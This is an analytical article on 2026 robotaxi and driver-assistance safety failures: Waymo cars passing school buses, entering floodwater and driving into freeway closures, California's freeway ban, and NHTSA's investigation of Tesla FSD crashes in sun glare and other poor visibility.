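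By December 1, the district had counted 20 citations since the start of the school year. Waymo attributed only 12 citations to the August software, so the cars may also have passed buses for other reasons.

At least one later incident involved human error. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, opened its own investigation in January 2026, and its preliminary findings appear in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of January 12, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus that was picking up students. The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the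 same stop, and there was no crash.

The car stopped and asked for help, so this was not a confident error by the driving policy. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its preliminary account does not explain why the agent gave the wrong answer. The system's design also matters, because one wrong answer was enough to send the car past the bus. A stricter system could keep the car stopped while its cameras detect flashing lights, whatever the agent answers.

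The incident also shows a limit of using help requests to remedy confident errors. Requesting help more often makes a system safer only if the people who answer are usually right, and they may have only a few seconds and a video image to judge from.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether a recall had stopped them from running school bus stop signs. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the remedy, and the agency also wants to find out what caused these later incidents, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

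Waymo's remedy did not end the violations. Most of them came after the remedy, but that period was much longer, so the remedy may still have made them rarer. For example, if there were 20 incidents in the two months before the remedy and 30 in the nine school months after it, 60% of the incidents would have happened after the remedy, but the monthly rate would have fallen by two thirds. The real numbers could be better or worse. The total is not public, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

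Waymo's claim that it received no citations between the end of March and early November 2026 is fairly good evidence of an improvement. It received 12 in the autumn of 2025, or about 1.7 a week. At that rate, it would have received about 34 over the roughly 20 school weeks in the later period. Zero would be almost impossible by chance if the cars met as many buses as before and camera and police coverage stayed the same.

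However, the number of citations also depends on who is monitoring the cars and, as the San Bruno U-turn showed, on whether police can cite a driverless car. Waymo's statement suggests that citations continued until about March, four months after the remedy. If so, a later change probably stopped them.

### Waymo and floodwater

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. This happened in San Antonio, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026).

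Waymo restricted its service the same day and decided on a recall four days later. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles. Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), describes the defect as slowing but not stopping for a potentially impassable flooded lane on higher-speed roads.

The car detected the hazard, so better detection alone would not have solved the problem. But the sensors may not have been able to tell how deep the water was, in which case the planner had to decide under uncertainty. If driving into deep water is 50 times as bad as stopping unnecessarily, the car should stop whenever the chance that the water is too deep exceeds 2%. (Stopping on a fast road also has risks, which may be why the defect concerned only such roads, though Waymo does not give this reason.)

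Slowing down is often a good response to uncertainty because it gives the system more time to collect information, but this helps only if the car can still stop. A car that enters deep water slowly can still lose control or get stuck.

The car slowed down, so this error doesn't meet the behavioural definition of a confident error. An engineer who searched the recordings for unexpected slowing could have found similar cases before one went wrong. The case is still useful because a monitor that treats any slowing as a safe response would have classified this drive as a success.

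The recall covers both generations of Waymo's system and every version of the software since March 2022. This suggests that Waymo had never built a response to flooded roads or had set it wrongly from the beginning, whereas the school-bus error appeared with one update. A tester could easily expose such an error by simulating a flooded road with a 40 mph limit, as long as the test required the car to stop.

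According to Waymo's recall filing, the first remedy consisted of weather-related restrictions and changes to the cars' maps, although Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) describes it as a software update. These measures keep cars away from places where flooding is likely, which reduces the number of encounters with water but not the chance of an error in each one. A car that met water from a burst pipe on a sunny day might still drive into it. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the recall.

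Even with the restrictions, Waymo's cars entered flooded streets, which led the company to pause service in Georgia and Texas in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. These may have been slower streets outside the scope of the recall, or places where the weather controls failed to predict flooding. Either way, a car needs to be able to handle water that the forecast missed.

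### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. In spring 2026, its cars drove into construction zones at least 13 times, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The table also includes the later incident that contributed to California's freeway ban.

| Date in 2026 | Place | Incursions | What the cars did |
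|---|---|---|---|
| April 11 | Phoenix | 1 | Passed ramp closure signs and entered a planned construction zone |
| April 19 | Phoenix | 5 | The same |
| May 18 | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Drove between cones into closed lanes |
| November 5 | US 101 near Burlingame | 3 | Entered an active construction closure |

Waymo says its cars in Phoenix did not recognise the closure signs, which suggests a sensing error. For the Bay Area, it says the system may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. Giving too much priority to other hazards is a decision error, because the car avoids one danger by moving into a lane where people may be working. Waymo does not say in the filing how many of the seven cars made each error.

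At least one car showed no obvious hesitation. Elliot Slade, a passenger, told CBS News that in May his Waymo sped up in a construction zone, among signs and flashing lights, with police in the distance. Police chased the car, which left the freeway and stopped in a residential area.

The 16 incursions happened on only four days, which would be extremely unlikely if they were independent. Cars in a fleet run the same or similar software, so if one misreads a closure, the next to arrive will often misread it too, whereas a human driver's mistake has no effect on how the next driver reads the cones.

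This clustering weakens the usual statistics. If 300 cars pass through closures without an error, the rule of three puts the error rate below about 1% per encounter. But if all 300 passed the same closure, the result is closer to a single successful test and is little evidence about a closure with different signs. Clustering also makes an error easier to notice, and an operator that reacts to the first incursion can keep its other cars away. On May 18, that would have prevented up to six of the seven incursions.

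Waymo restricted freeway driving after the Phoenix events until it had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures. It restricted it again after May 18. The first version of the recall report, which NHTSA received on June 17, described the remedy only in general terms. The version of July 2 lists three changes to the software:

- The system is better at recognising freeway construction zones, which addresses the error of sensing.
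- It gives construction zones more appropriate priority over other hazards, which addresses the error of deciding.
- It slows the car down when it detects that the car may already be in a construction zone. This limits the harm if both of the other changes fail.

Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered one. It began updating the cars on June 16, resumed freeway driving on June 25 and finished updating the fleet by June 29.

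### California's freeway ban

The repair appeared to work for about four months. On November 5, three cars entered the closure near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which police slow down all the traffic behind them. An officer had to swerve in front of the car to slow it down, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026).

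The second incident probably involved a different error. Waymo's June remedy included a better response to emergency vehicles, but according to the recall report, this applied when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. If the car on Interstate 280 detected no construction, the improvement would not have helped. In both situations, the car must give way on an open road it could normally use, because people have temporarily changed the rules.

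On November 11, the California DMV banned Waymo from testing driverless cars or carrying passengers in them on any of the state's freeways. It called the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets. It emphasised that the encounters on US 101 had caused no injuries or collisions, and called them "largely isolated incidents".

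Nobody was hurt in the 16 incursions, but that is weak evidence that they were safe. Whether a car hits a worker depends on where the workers are standing when it arrives, and 16 incursions are too few to measure that risk. If an average of one incursion in 20 injured somebody, there would still be a 44% chance of no injuries in 16. That chance would be higher if the incursions were clustered, because cars that entered the same empty stretch of a closure would all miss the workers.

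The word "isolated" is also hard to reconcile with the table. Waymo had restricted freeway driving and changed its software after the earlier incursions, and the DMV says the November incidents happened despite those measures. It remains unclear whether the three cars in November repeated the earlier error. They may have missed the closure, or detected it and prioritized wrongly. As with school buses, a repair can remove one cause of a failure while another cause produces the same result.

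The ban will remain until Waymo shows that its corrections work and that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. The DMV has not published how many closures the cars must handle or how varied they must be. A mileage target would be a poor measure because a car can drive thousands of freeway miles without encountering a closure.

Waymo says it will continue testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) suggests that it may do so outside California. These tests could work well if Waymo sends the cars to planned closures, which would greatly increase the number of encounters. People also recognise cones and roadworks easily, so they should miss few errors. If a specialist takes over early, Waymo would still have to work out what the car would have done.

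### Tesla and poor visibility

At least some of the Waymo cars, and perhaps most, detected the hazard but made a bad decision. NHTSA is investigating crashes of Teslas that were using FSD (Supervised) or its earlier beta version in sun glare, dust and other conditions that reduce what a camera can record. These cars apparently failed to detect what was in front of them.

Tesla stopped using radar in mid-2021 and switched to cameras alone. To compensate for poor visibility, it introduced software meant to detect when the cameras are degraded and warn the driver. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, in October 2024 after four crashes. By the time it closed the evaluation in March 2026, the agency had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

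In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each, the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The planner may have worked correctly in these further crashes, because keeping the same speed is reasonable when perception reports no vehicle ahead. This is the same problem of missed objects seen in the detector experiments. The system also failed to detect the degradation. Detecting it would have given the system a second chance to prevent the crash, by warning the driver that an apparently empty road might not be empty.

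The driver is supposed to be a third protection, but low sun that blinds a camera may also blind the driver. Drivers may therefore be least able to correct the system when it most needs correction. Radar does not depend on visible light, so it could have detected some of the vehicles the system missed. In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026). The title alone does not show what the document contains or whether radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

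Tesla reported the fatal crash of November 28, 2023, to NHTSA seven months later, on June 27, 2024, and began developing an update to its warning software the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though the effect could have been only an earlier warning. Tesla has also said that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates camera degradation from glare, but NHTSA's documents contain no test of this claim.

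Nobody outside Tesla can easily check whether the update helped. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released it or which cars had received it, so the agency could not compare crashes before and after the update. Waymo owns its cars and could date its school-bus remedy to within two weeks, so NHTSA could sort those incidents into ones before and after the remedy.

The number of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all relevant crashes, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting during part of the period. Engineers are also less likely to notice that crashes in glare have a common cause if those crashes aren't labelled the same way.

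NHTSA has since upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, the last investigative stage before it decides what to do. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million. In the opening document, NHTSA extends its concern to the updated warning software and lists six more recent incidents to examine.

NHTSA sent Tesla detailed questions on July 2 in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Tesla's answers were due on August 12, but NHTSA extended the deadline for some of them in its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The investigation still appeared to be open in October, when Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described it as under way.

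Digital Trends also reports a more recent crash that resembles Waymo's problem with closures. On October 13, 2026, a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, marked with cones, flares and emergency lights, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he was asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators have not confirmed that the system was on, but the car's data logs could show whether it was. If the system was driving, investigators would need to find out whether it had detected the cones, flares or patrol car before it drove into the closure.
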